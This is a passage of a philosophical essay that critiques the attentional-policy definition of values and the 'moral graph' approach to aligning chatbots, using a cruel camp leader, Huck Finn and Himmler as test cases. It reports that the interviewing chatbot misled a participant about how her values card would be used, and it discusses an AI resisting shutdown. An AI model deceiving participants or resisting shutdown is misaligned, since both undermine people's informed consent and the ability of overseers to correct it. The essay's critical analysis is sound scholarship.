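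Conrad considers this kind of watchfulness part of living well, so by the 2024 definition it is a constitutive attentional policy. Klingefjord and colleagues say the chooser must find something beautiful, good or true in a criterion, but they don't require him to be right about it. They add that in a meaningful choice people can see the options as noble or base, virtuous or vicious, and Conrad thinks forgiving would be base.

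Edelman's tests give the same result. Conrad has several unconnected reasons for his policy, and he would keep it even if the boys obeyed him just as well without it. He wouldn't let a clone do the punishing, and he thinks his life would be smaller if he stopped noticing slights.

Edelman's examples leave room for such a policy. His older essay lists "honestly, openly, generously, without mercy" as values about how to treat people. The same list appears in Values-Based Data Science & Design, but as an illustration of attentional policies in general, which can be instrumental. Acting without mercy isn't always cruel, since an editor can be merciless with a friend's prose for the friend's sake. But neither text adds a condition that would admit the editor's policy and exclude Conrad's.

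### Does meaning require a worthy object?

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2010) gives a reason to deny that Conrad's life is meaningful, however it feels to him. She holds that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. Her examples include staying up all night to sew wings on her daughter's butterfly costume and struggling to get a philosophy article right. She does these things out of love for something she thinks is worth the trouble, rather than for her own good or out of duty. Conrad is drawn to punishing disloyalty and acts on it, but if Wolf is right, what he is devoted to does not deserve his devotion.

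It is harder to say why the object doesn't deserve it. Wolf treats meaning as distinct from morality, so a project isn't worthless just because it is immoral. John Koethe, who comments on her lectures in the same book, discusses Gauguin, who neglected his family in order to paint. If the paintings are magnificent, Gauguin had a worthy object whatever he did to his family. Conrad might say he has one too, since many people admire loyalty and think betrayal deserves a response. Another commentator, Robert Adams, asks whether people need impartial moral judgement to ensure that what they love is at least morally acceptable. Such a requirement would exclude Conrad more directly, but would also bring meaning much closer to morality than Wolf does.

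Subjectivists deny that a meaningful life requires anything of objective worth. Nomy Arpaly, also commenting on Wolf, thinks it is enough that a life fulfills the person who lives it. She argues that Wolf doesn't need the condition of objective worth to rule out lives such as one spent gazing at a goldfish, because no normal adult would find such a life fulfilling. Jonathan Haidt agrees, and adds that a philosophical standard of worth could be elitist and wrongly dismiss pursuits, such as horse breeding, that people engage in deeply. He thinks people find meaning by becoming absorbed in a project and building their lives and relationships around it.

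Human nature may keep people from spending their lives gazing at goldfish, but it doesn't keep them from living like Conrad. Many normal adults have found it absorbing to dominate others, and some have built careers and friendships around it. Haidt also thinks people would find meaning more easily if they took part in collective rituals and projects, but a group can bond over persecuting someone as well as over singing in a choir. A subjectivist can accept all this and say without contradiction that Conrad's life is both meaningful and bad, just as one can say that a bad man was happy.

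Campbell and Nyholm (2015), in *Anti-Meaning and Why It Matters*, argue that a life or activity can be not only meaningful or meaningless but also "anti-meaningful", the polar opposite of meaningful. They sketch four theories of anti-meaning that correspond to four leading theories of meaning. For example, someone who thinks meaning comes from doing good could say that anti-meaning comes from doing harm. On that view, a leader who slept through the whole camp had a meaningless summer, and Conrad had an anti-meaningful one. But someone who thinks meaning is just fulfilment would presumably say that anti-meaning comes from feelings such as disgust at what one is doing, which Conrad doesn't have. So the idea helps to distinguish a wicked life from an empty one, but only for people who already accept an objective standard. In *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life*, Nyholm and Campbell also ask whether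 there are good reasons to adopt the concept at all.

None of this affects Edelman's claim about the experience of meaning, since Conrad's evenings at camp could feel deeply meaningful to him even if Wolf is right that they aren't.

### How people judge immoral lives

*The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson, 2021) reports six experiments, with a total of 2,539 participants, on how people judge how meaningful someone else's life is. In the first two, the person's feelings, such as interest and fulfilment, and the objective conditions of the life, such as its effects on others, contributed independently to these judgments. The next two found that people think positive feelings make a life more meaningful even when they come from something senseless, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. In the last two, participants did not think that people engaged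 in morally bad activities had meaningful lives, even if they felt fulfilled.

These judgements don't fit either theory neatly. Wolf requires attraction and worth together, so on her view the copyist's enjoyment should add no meaning if the copying is worthless. A subjectivist would have to call the fulfilled wrongdoer's life meaningful. Participants seem to have minded pointlessness less than wickedness. Later experiments based on Wolf's theory also found that people see more meaning in lives spent pursuing valuable goals competently and successfully.

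One explanation is that calling a life "meaningful" praises it, and people don't like to praise a wrongdoer. Researchers could check this by asking separately whether the wrongdoer's life was meaningful and whether it felt meaningful to him. The current results show how people use the word, not what Conrad feels. They are still awkward for Edelman's vocabulary, since many people would probably refuse to call the punishment of homesick boys a "source of meaning".

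### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

Edelman says in his older essay that negative feelings may alert people to errors in their values, so he might hope that Conrad will eventually feel bad about the boy with the pans. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) shows how unreliable such feelings can be as a warning.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery on a raft. As they approach free territory, Huck begins to feel guilty, because the adults around him have taught him that Jim is somebody's property, and Jim's owner has never done Huck any harm. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it and lies to protect his friend. Afterwards he thinks he was weak and did wrong, and he never considers that the morality he was taught might be mistaken. Bennett concludes that Huck has a bad morality, and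 that his sympathy for Jim overrides it.

Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and helped organise the murder of Europe's Jews. In a 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler acknowledged that the killing was hard to bear, and praised his men for going through with it while remaining, as he saw it, decent. On Bennett's reading, Himmler also had a bad morality and some human sympathy, but he acted on the morality.

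Huck felt guilty about saving Jim, and Himmler felt some strain about mass murder. If a bad feeling were enough to show that something needed correcting, Himmler should have stopped, but Huck should also have handed Jim over. Bennett recommends that people check their principles against their sympathies, but he doesn't think sympathy should always win. A mother has to let the doctor examine her sick child even if the child screams at the sight of the doctor. So people need something besides the feelings themselves to decide which ones to trust.

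The attentional account classifies Huck and Himmler strangely. Huck can't betray Jim because he has noticed how much Jim trusts him. But he regards this softness as a failing rather than as part of living well, so by the 2024 definition it isn't one of his values. Himmler seems to have thought that a good man watches for softness in himself and overcomes it. That is a constitutive attentional policy, so the definition counts it as a value.

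Edelman could reply that Huck values friendship without realising it, and that a good interviewer would bring this out. That is plausible, since nobody has ever asked Huck how he wants to live. But the interviewer would give more weight to Huck's sympathy than to his sincere opinion about right and wrong. If she treated Himmler the same way, she would conclude that his real value was his reluctance, not his hardness. These charitable readings would depend on her own belief that sympathy is better than hardness.

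### Violence that feels required

Himmler is an extreme case, but the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most people who commit violence feel that it is right, and often that it is their duty. They draw on cases from many societies, including parents who beat children to teach them respect and men who kill to restore their family's honour. Their theory, which would easily cover Conrad, is that people use violence to make their relationships what they think those relationships should be. They may want to keep a group united, enforce rank, get even or see that people get what they deserve.

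A critic can object that this uses the word "moral" too broadly. If any wish to put a relationship right counts as a moral motive, then so does a jealous husband's wish to teach his wife a lesson, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. Violent people also have an obvious reason to describe what they did as a duty, and people can sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their choice. These objections weaken the claim that most violence is morally motivated. But bad values exist even if only a few of the people who hurt others think that doing so is part of a good life.

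Feeling that violence is required isn't enough to make it a value, however. One father may beat his son because custom demands it, but wish that he and his son could be free of the custom. His neighbour may be proud of how quickly he notices an insult, and pity men who don't. Only the neighbour has something like a value in Edelman's sense, and evidence that violence felt obligatory doesn't distinguish the two men.

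### Is Conrad's policy really a value?

Edelman's most natural defence is that a policy like Conrad's is really something other than a value, such as a fear, a norm or a social vision. Klingefjord and colleagues say that conflicts between values are often illusory because one of the "values" is really a slogan meant to justify some social order. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Edelman applies a similar idea to masculinity. He says part of it is a norm about how macho men should be, but part may be a personal way of living, such as living self-reliantly in the woods, which he thinks may be honourable and deserve protection.

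This defence will sometimes be correct. If Conrad is terrified of being abandoned, he should lose interest in spying on the boys once he is sure that nobody will leave him. If he wants all boys to respect their elders, he has a social vision. An interviewer can check both possibilities without deciding whether Conrad's behaviour is wrong. But Conrad might not care how other men run their cabins, and might find a summer without betrayals rather dull. If Edelman still insisted that Conrad must be acting out of fear, because nobody could really value such a thing, he would be arguing in a circle.

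An interviewer could avoid this by looking equally hard for fears beneath admirable policies. A generous woman may be afraid that people won't like her. If a hidden fear disqualifies Conrad's policy, it should disqualify hers too. The masculinity example needs the same care, since a man might find both the woods and the feeling of dominating other men personally meaningful. Edelman is right to prefer the woods, but his definition doesn't explain why they are better.

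Edelman could instead say that Conrad would give up his policy if he learned more. He would then be conceding that the policy is a value now, because he thinks people often have values that contain errors. It is also unclear what Conrad would learn, since moral learning as Klingefjord and colleagues describe it does not rely on an ultimate principle. Conrad might learn that the boy who complained was homesick, not disloyal. He would accept this correction, but it would only make him more accurate about whom to punish.

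In *Transcript of EP 325*, a Jim Rutt Show interview about the 2025 paper, Edelman suggests that people want to find wiser values, but not wiser tastes. Nobody who prefers vanilla wants to be taught to prefer chocolate, but someone new to hiring may be glad of a mentor. Conrad would like a mentor too, perhaps an older man who can spot a traitor from small details of his behavior. Conrad might well come to consider this man's value wiser than his own, because it clarified what he had been looking for all along.

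Learning would lead Conrad away from cruelty only if he learned that the boys' misery matters. Perhaps everyone would learn this with enough time and experience, but that is a large empirical claim, and the definition of wisdom doesn't support it. Edelman could count only changes towards kindness as moral learning, but that would make the claim true by definition.

The remaining defence is that other people wouldn't judge Conrad's value to be wise. Most Americans today probably wouldn't, but in Huck's town most of the people whose opinion counted would have said that a boy who learned to return runaways had grown wiser. Asking Jim and everyone else in slavery would have improved the result. But requiring that they be asked, and that their answers count equally, adds a moral standard that isn't part of the definition of a value. Most people now accept this modest standard, but it still may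 not be enough, because a majority can agree on how to treat a small group it despises.

How researchers choose the judges matters too. Edelman says in the Clearer Thinking interview that participants in the 2023 trial could judge a change of values only if they could relate to the value. This makes sense if the aim is informed answers, but people who can relate to watching for disloyalty may be the least likely to see what is wrong with it. Klingefjord and colleagues also limit their claims about resisting ideological influence to participants who mean well. They add that their approach isn't well suited to situations fundamentally about power, where one side wins only if the other loses.

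This last defence is still the most useful, because it allows people to accept that Conrad has a value while judging that nobody should adopt it.

### Can a theory fix the structure of values but not their content?

Edelman and colleagues claim that models such as the attentional account specify how values are structured "without predetermining their content". If their comparison with a grammar is accurate, Conrad's policy qualifies as a value, because people can use the same grammar to make promises or threats.

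However, they also want these models to distinguish "legitimate values", such as love, responsibility and community, from other signals, such as tastes, fads and addictions. Conrad's policy fits neither group. It isn't a passing taste or a craving, but most people wouldn't group it with values like love.

Edelman and colleagues discuss further restrictions, some of which would exclude Conrad. One, taken from the philosopher David Velleman, is that values are considerations that remain beneficial from many people's standpoints, as honesty tends to. Another, which they apply to norms and principles, is that people should be able to justify them with reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. The boys could reasonably reject being punished for homesickness. But both restrictions give the boys' point of view more weight than Conrad does, and that is a decision about content. Wanting to show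 that the rejection of slavery was real progress is also a decision about content, because Edelman and colleagues say that more general moral principles support that change, and those principles aren't part of any grammar.

Edelman and colleagues want researchers who study preferences to acknowledge their assumptions about what is worth caring about, and this advice applies equally to their own work on values.

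Jim Rutt, the programme's host, asked Edelman how someone who designs a grammar of values can avoid building in their own. Edelman answered that this is a question about what the grammar can express. He would check that it fits values people already recognise and excludes things that plainly aren't values, such as the phrase "purple flamingos". This is a good way to catch nonsense, but Conrad's policy isn't nonsense, so somebody has to decide whether to list it as a value or a non-value before running the test. The test will then show only whether the grammar matches that decision.

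Edelman also says in the interview that by values he means wise ways of living, or things to do with what people find meaningful, and that he considers these equivalent. They can't be equivalent if Conrad finds his policy meaningful and it isn't wise. In that case, the theory either restricts the content of values by requiring them to be wise, or counts Conrad's policy as a value because he finds it meaningful.

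A weaker claim of neutrality is easier to defend. Edelman and colleagues say they aren't committed to a single ultimate good or to a moral theory such as utilitarianism, and this remains true even if they exclude cruelty. They can leave people free to live by bell-ringing, scholarship or good breakfasts without ranking these. But it would be simpler to let the definition describe whatever people live by, Conrad included, and to make the moral judgement separately. "Value" would then no longer be a term of approval, and helping people live by their values wouldn't always be good. A camp that wanted to help all its leaders live by their values would also need rules about how they may treat the boys, and it couldn't get those rules just by collecting the leaders' cards.

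## Do the values a person lives by tell us how AI should treat others?

Values cards can't supply rules for how an AI should treat people just by being accurate, even when the values on them are good ones. Suppose Martin's card describes him correctly, and developers want to use it to decide how a chatbot should answer parents. They would have to reason roughly like this:

- When Martin gives a child a chore, he looks for a job that somebody would miss.
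- That is a wise thing to look for in this context.
- Anyone in this context should look for it.
- An AI advising a stranger about a child is in this context.

An accurate card supports only the claim about Martin. To show that his policy is wise, someone would have to compare it with other ways of choosing chores. Klingefjord and colleagues define wisdom relative to a person, so their definition covers what Martin considers wiser. A majority vote adds only that many people agree with him.

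It takes more to show that everyone should do as Martin does. A ten-year-old who already cooks for his sick grandfather, and worries about him while at school, doesn't need another job that somebody would miss if he didn't do it. Developers could limit the context to children with too little responsibility. Even then, another father might look for jobs his son will enjoy, and the two policies could be on a par, in Chang's sense. Martin could then live by his own policy without thinking the other father mistaken.

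The chatbot's situation also differs from Martin's. Martin was choosing a chore for a daughter he had known for eleven years, and he could have taken the dog back after a bad week. The chatbot has to decide what to say to a parent it met a minute ago, with only the parent's side of the story. The moral graph leaves out this difference because it describes a context in a short phrase, such as "When advising someone in distress", which doesn't specify whether the adviser is a sister, a priest or ChatGPT.

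### A card for Christians only

Klingefjord and colleagues print one complete interview, and it is a hard case for their method because they chose the participant whose first answer about abortion seemed the most ideological. When the chatbot asked how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, the participant replied that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder.

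When the chatbot asked about a difficult decision of her own, she said she had once thought she was pregnant. She was in college and already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Looking back, she thinks about how others would feel, how scared she was and how little she considered the outcome. She added that the Bible will guide her if she remembers to look to it.

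The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not following them, and situations where they guide the user's decisions.

The card hardly meets the paper's own definition of a value. It is close to a rule that people should follow their religion, written as a list. The item about situations describes when the value applies, not what to look for. The item about consequences looks instrumental. Feelings of loyalty could be part of living well, but the woman had mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident, which is a question about benefits. It should have asked whether she would still turn to the Bible if she could be just as confident without it. The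 card also leaves out how others would feel, which she had said she now thinks about.

She approved the card, but only for Christians. She believes that Jesus is the only way to God, so she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considers a false religion. The chatbot answered that her card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but she refused again. When it asked her to think only about her own dealings with ChatGPT, she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

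The chatbot misinformed her. The researchers pool the cards to build a shared target for training models, and the chatbot had asked in its first message how ChatGPT should answer somebody else. Her card ended up in a part of the moral graph about religion. Under the winning value there, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider each person's relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a further step away from ideology, but it may be even further from what she had agreed to.

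They add that 89% of participants whose value lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they give 89% as the share who thought their value had ended up in a fair position. People can think they lost fairly without agreeing with the winner, as voters often do.

The woman saw the difference between what she lives by and what ChatGPT should do for everyone, and the chatbot got past her objection by changing the subject from one to the other. It had also replaced her view of what is right for everyone with the view that all people should get help following their own faith. This is a principle of religious toleration, which she had rejected twice, though many people would consider it a good rule for a public chatbot.

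### Personal ideals and shared rules

Edelman's 2021 draft should have made this problem easy to see, because it doesn't count social visions as values, and a rule for how ChatGPT treats all its users is a social vision. The summaries on the cards begin with what "ChatGPT should" do, so people using this format have to state something the definition excludes.

Edelman could reply that participants supply only the values, and that the moral graph turns them into a rule. This division is sensible, but participants vote on whether somebody became wiser by changing values, and people can become wiser by adopting a value that no institution should promote. For example, a man may become wiser by learning to live in silence among monks, but silence would be a bad value for running a helpline.

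The philosopher Peter Strawson (1961), in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, distinguished personal ideals from the rules that make living together possible. People form pictures of an ideal life, such as one of service, personal honour, contemplation or refined luxury. These pictures conflict, and one person may feel drawn to several. Someone who lives by one can also want other people to live by the others. Strawson found it intolerable to think that the ideal life should be the same for everyone.

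Rules are different because a community can exist only if its members can regularly expect certain things of one another. Many of these demands come with a position, such as parent, soldier or teacher, and they vary between societies. But Strawson thinks almost any moral system will recognise some claim to be helped, to be protected from injury and not to be deceived. He thinks it will also require people who insist on a claim to acknowledge the same kind of claim from others.

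The participant's faith is an ideal in Strawson's sense, and she may hope that every girl comes to share it. But if she wouldn't accept a chatbot that steered her daughter towards Islam, she can't fairly ask a Muslim mother to accept one that steers girls towards Christ. She might answer that the cases differ because Christianity is true. The Muslim mother would say the same of Islam, so the two need a rule that doesn't depend on settling which religion is true.

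Strawson's basic claims give a chatbot little guidance, however. ChatGPT could avoid deceiving or injuring the pregnant girl and still not help her. His idea of reciprocity also fits a chatbot awkwardly, since it isn't clear that a chatbot has interests that could give it claims on its users. It makes more sense to address the demands to the company that runs it. Strawson also points out that the group with power in a society can impose demands on people who have no say in them. This is a good reason to ask the public how a chatbot should behave, as Klingefjord and colleagues did, instead of letting the company decide.

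### How readily people prescribe their own ideals

People who are asked to make rules for others tend to apply their own ideals. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) had 303 participants in Cologne decide which options a stranger could choose from. Each menu had three payment options. On one menu, the stranger could get €15 in six months; €2 that day plus €12 in six months; or €4 that day plus €2 in six months. Participants could withhold one or two options, and they could also just advise against an option. Their own pay didn't depend on what they did for the stranger.

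Ambuehl and colleagues report that, on average, participants withheld the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one only 5.1%. When they withheld something, they said in 65% of cases that the stranger was better off with the smaller menu. In the main part of the experiment, only 38.3% of participants never withheld anything.

The participants who chose most patiently for themselves imposed the most patience on strangers, as if they were trying to bring strangers' choices into line with their own ideals. If participants had been protecting strangers from a temptation they give in to themselves, the impatient ones should have imposed the most patience. Participants also wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they did. The same pattern appeared in their opinions about real policies. For example, lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes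 in another country.

These choices were about money, not about how to live, and withholding an option is more forceful than giving advice. But the results show that people can sincerely want to help a stranger and still impose their own ideals on him. Someone who lists what ChatGPT should attend to may also be imposing their own ideals on the people who use it.

More encouragingly, participants adjusted to what they learned about the stranger. On average, they let him take about €0.31 more on the day if he described himself as impatient and happy about it than if he described himself as impatient and often regretting his decisions. So people may be less inclined to prescribe their own ideals when they know something about the person affected.

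### What is different about an AI

Some ideals suit a person better than a machine, however many people share them. Klingefjord and colleagues concede this, noting that an AI's ideal role in therapy may differ from a human therapist's. For example, a therapist who has lost a child may tell a grieving client so, but a chatbot that said this would be lying. A chatbot is also available at any hour, while a therapist sees clients only in limited sessions, so the chatbot has more reason to watch for signs that the client has stopped talking to anyone else.

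The number of people an AI influences also matters. A woman who encourages her friends to go to church influences a few people, who also listen to their other friends. Klingefjord and colleagues note that a chatbot can talk with hundreds of millions of people, and that a human in that position would have some moral learning to do. They also argue that people who enter a new context, such as medicine or parenting, tend to develop new values. By the same reasoning, an AI may need values that nobody has yet had reason to develop. They admit that the moral graph may do poorly in areas where no humans have become wise.

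The clearest examples involve power. Many AI safety researchers think a powerful AI should let people shut it down. People may value knowing when to retire, but nobody lives by a willingness to be switched off. People may even admire a founder who fights to keep control of her company because she thinks her partners will ruin it. The same determination could be disastrous in a powerful AI whose values were slightly wrong.

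An AI also usually lacks a shared history with the person it advises. A woman may cover for her brother after he dents a neighbour's car, partly because he has done as much for her. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models consistently judge fairness to be right and decide accordingly, even though they predict that people will often act from loyalty. The paper warns that such advice can feel detached from how people live. But a chatbot can consider the sister's loyalty when it advises her without sharing that loyalty, just as a good doctor can consider a patient's faith without sharing it.

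Some evidence suggests that people judge machines differently from how they judge other people. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, and that discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. Less outrage doesn't necessarily mean lower standards, because people may not suspect an algorithm of malice. The findings also don't show what people want a machine to attend to when it gives advice. But they are a reason to ask people directly how they want machines to behave, instead of assuming they would want a chatbot to behave as they would.

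### What makes a good assistant?

A different approach starts from the AI's role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than match one user's preferences or the whole of human morality. They think developers already do something like this. The people companies pay to compare a model's answers usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which they would personally enjoy.

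On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. It respects the person's values and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may try to dissuade an angry person from hurting someone, and may refuse to help with direct harm.

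The assistant can do all of this without sharing the user's ideals, and much of it would be an odd ideal for a person to live by. For example, a mother who stayed neutral about every hard choice her daughter faced would seem cold.

The right standards also depend on the AI's role. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests he seek help elsewhere. From a mental health screener, this would seem badly wrong. From a maths tutor, it might seem a reasonable limit, though a kinder reply would be better. The company behind the chatbot also shapes the relationship, so a user who thinks he is confiding in a friend is dealing with a business as well.

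Calling an AI an "assistant" doesn't fully settle how it should treat people, because people disagree about what good assistance is. The participant in the abortion interview may think that a good assistant tells the girl what God wants. A general-purpose chatbot's role can also change during a conversation, as when a student asking about fractions mentions that she hasn't eaten for two days. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide on the standards collectively, and they count the moral graph among the methods already moving in this direction. So their proposal could still use values cards, but the cards would record something different.

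### What experience can contribute

People's values may not settle how an AI should behave, but their experience can show what a good adviser attends to. A woman who once considered an abortion may remember the nurse who asked whether anybody was pressuring her, and the aunt who never let her finish a sentence. She knows things about advising a pregnant girl that a philosopher or an engineer might miss.

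Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that their method can identify expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are, and they have some evidence for this. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations. It rose towards the top of the moral graph's ranking as more participants judged which values were wiser, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes.

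This is promising, but 78% of those conversations led to something else. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card seems to count as an expert too, since she said she would have had an abortion if she had been pregnant. Experience evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same value. The result would also mean more if "Informed Autonomy" were less common among people who had never faced the decision.

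Still, the case for listening to these women is strong, because they have been in the girl's position. They know from experience what helped and what didn't, which is different from the values they live by. A woman may have been grateful for a counsellor's neutrality and yet be far from neutral with her own friends.

### A better question

The chatbot asked participants what ChatGPT should consider, then asked about their own choices, and treated the answers to the second question as answers to the first. It could instead ask:

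> Imagine you are the one asking for help. The AI knows only what you tell it, and it will follow the same policy with people of every faith and political party. What should it pay attention to when it answers you?

This would close most of the gap, because participants would describe how an AI should treat a stranger, and nobody would have to infer it from how they treat their friends. It would also put them in the position of the person who needs help. A follow-up could test for reciprocity by asking whether they would accept the policy if people whose religion they reject had proposed it.

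The interview participant might have said that the AI should find out how frightened the girl is, whether she has thought about how others would feel, and what her faith means to her. The first two come from the participant's own memory of college, and all three would also suit a Muslim girl. Or the participant might have insisted that no AI should ever encourage a false religion. In that case, the researchers should have recorded a disagreement about how a public chatbot ought to behave, instead of submitting a card she had accepted only in part.

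Participants may not know what they want from an AI until they see how it behaves. Researchers could show them how a model would apply their list to several girls, such as one from a Muslim family and one whose boyfriend is reading over her shoulder, and then let them revise it. The paternalism experiments suggest that such details would affect their answers. Questions like this still wouldn't produce a norm about accepting shutdown, because someone asking for advice has no reason to think about shutdown. That norm has to come from people who have considered what a powerful AI might do if its values were wrong.
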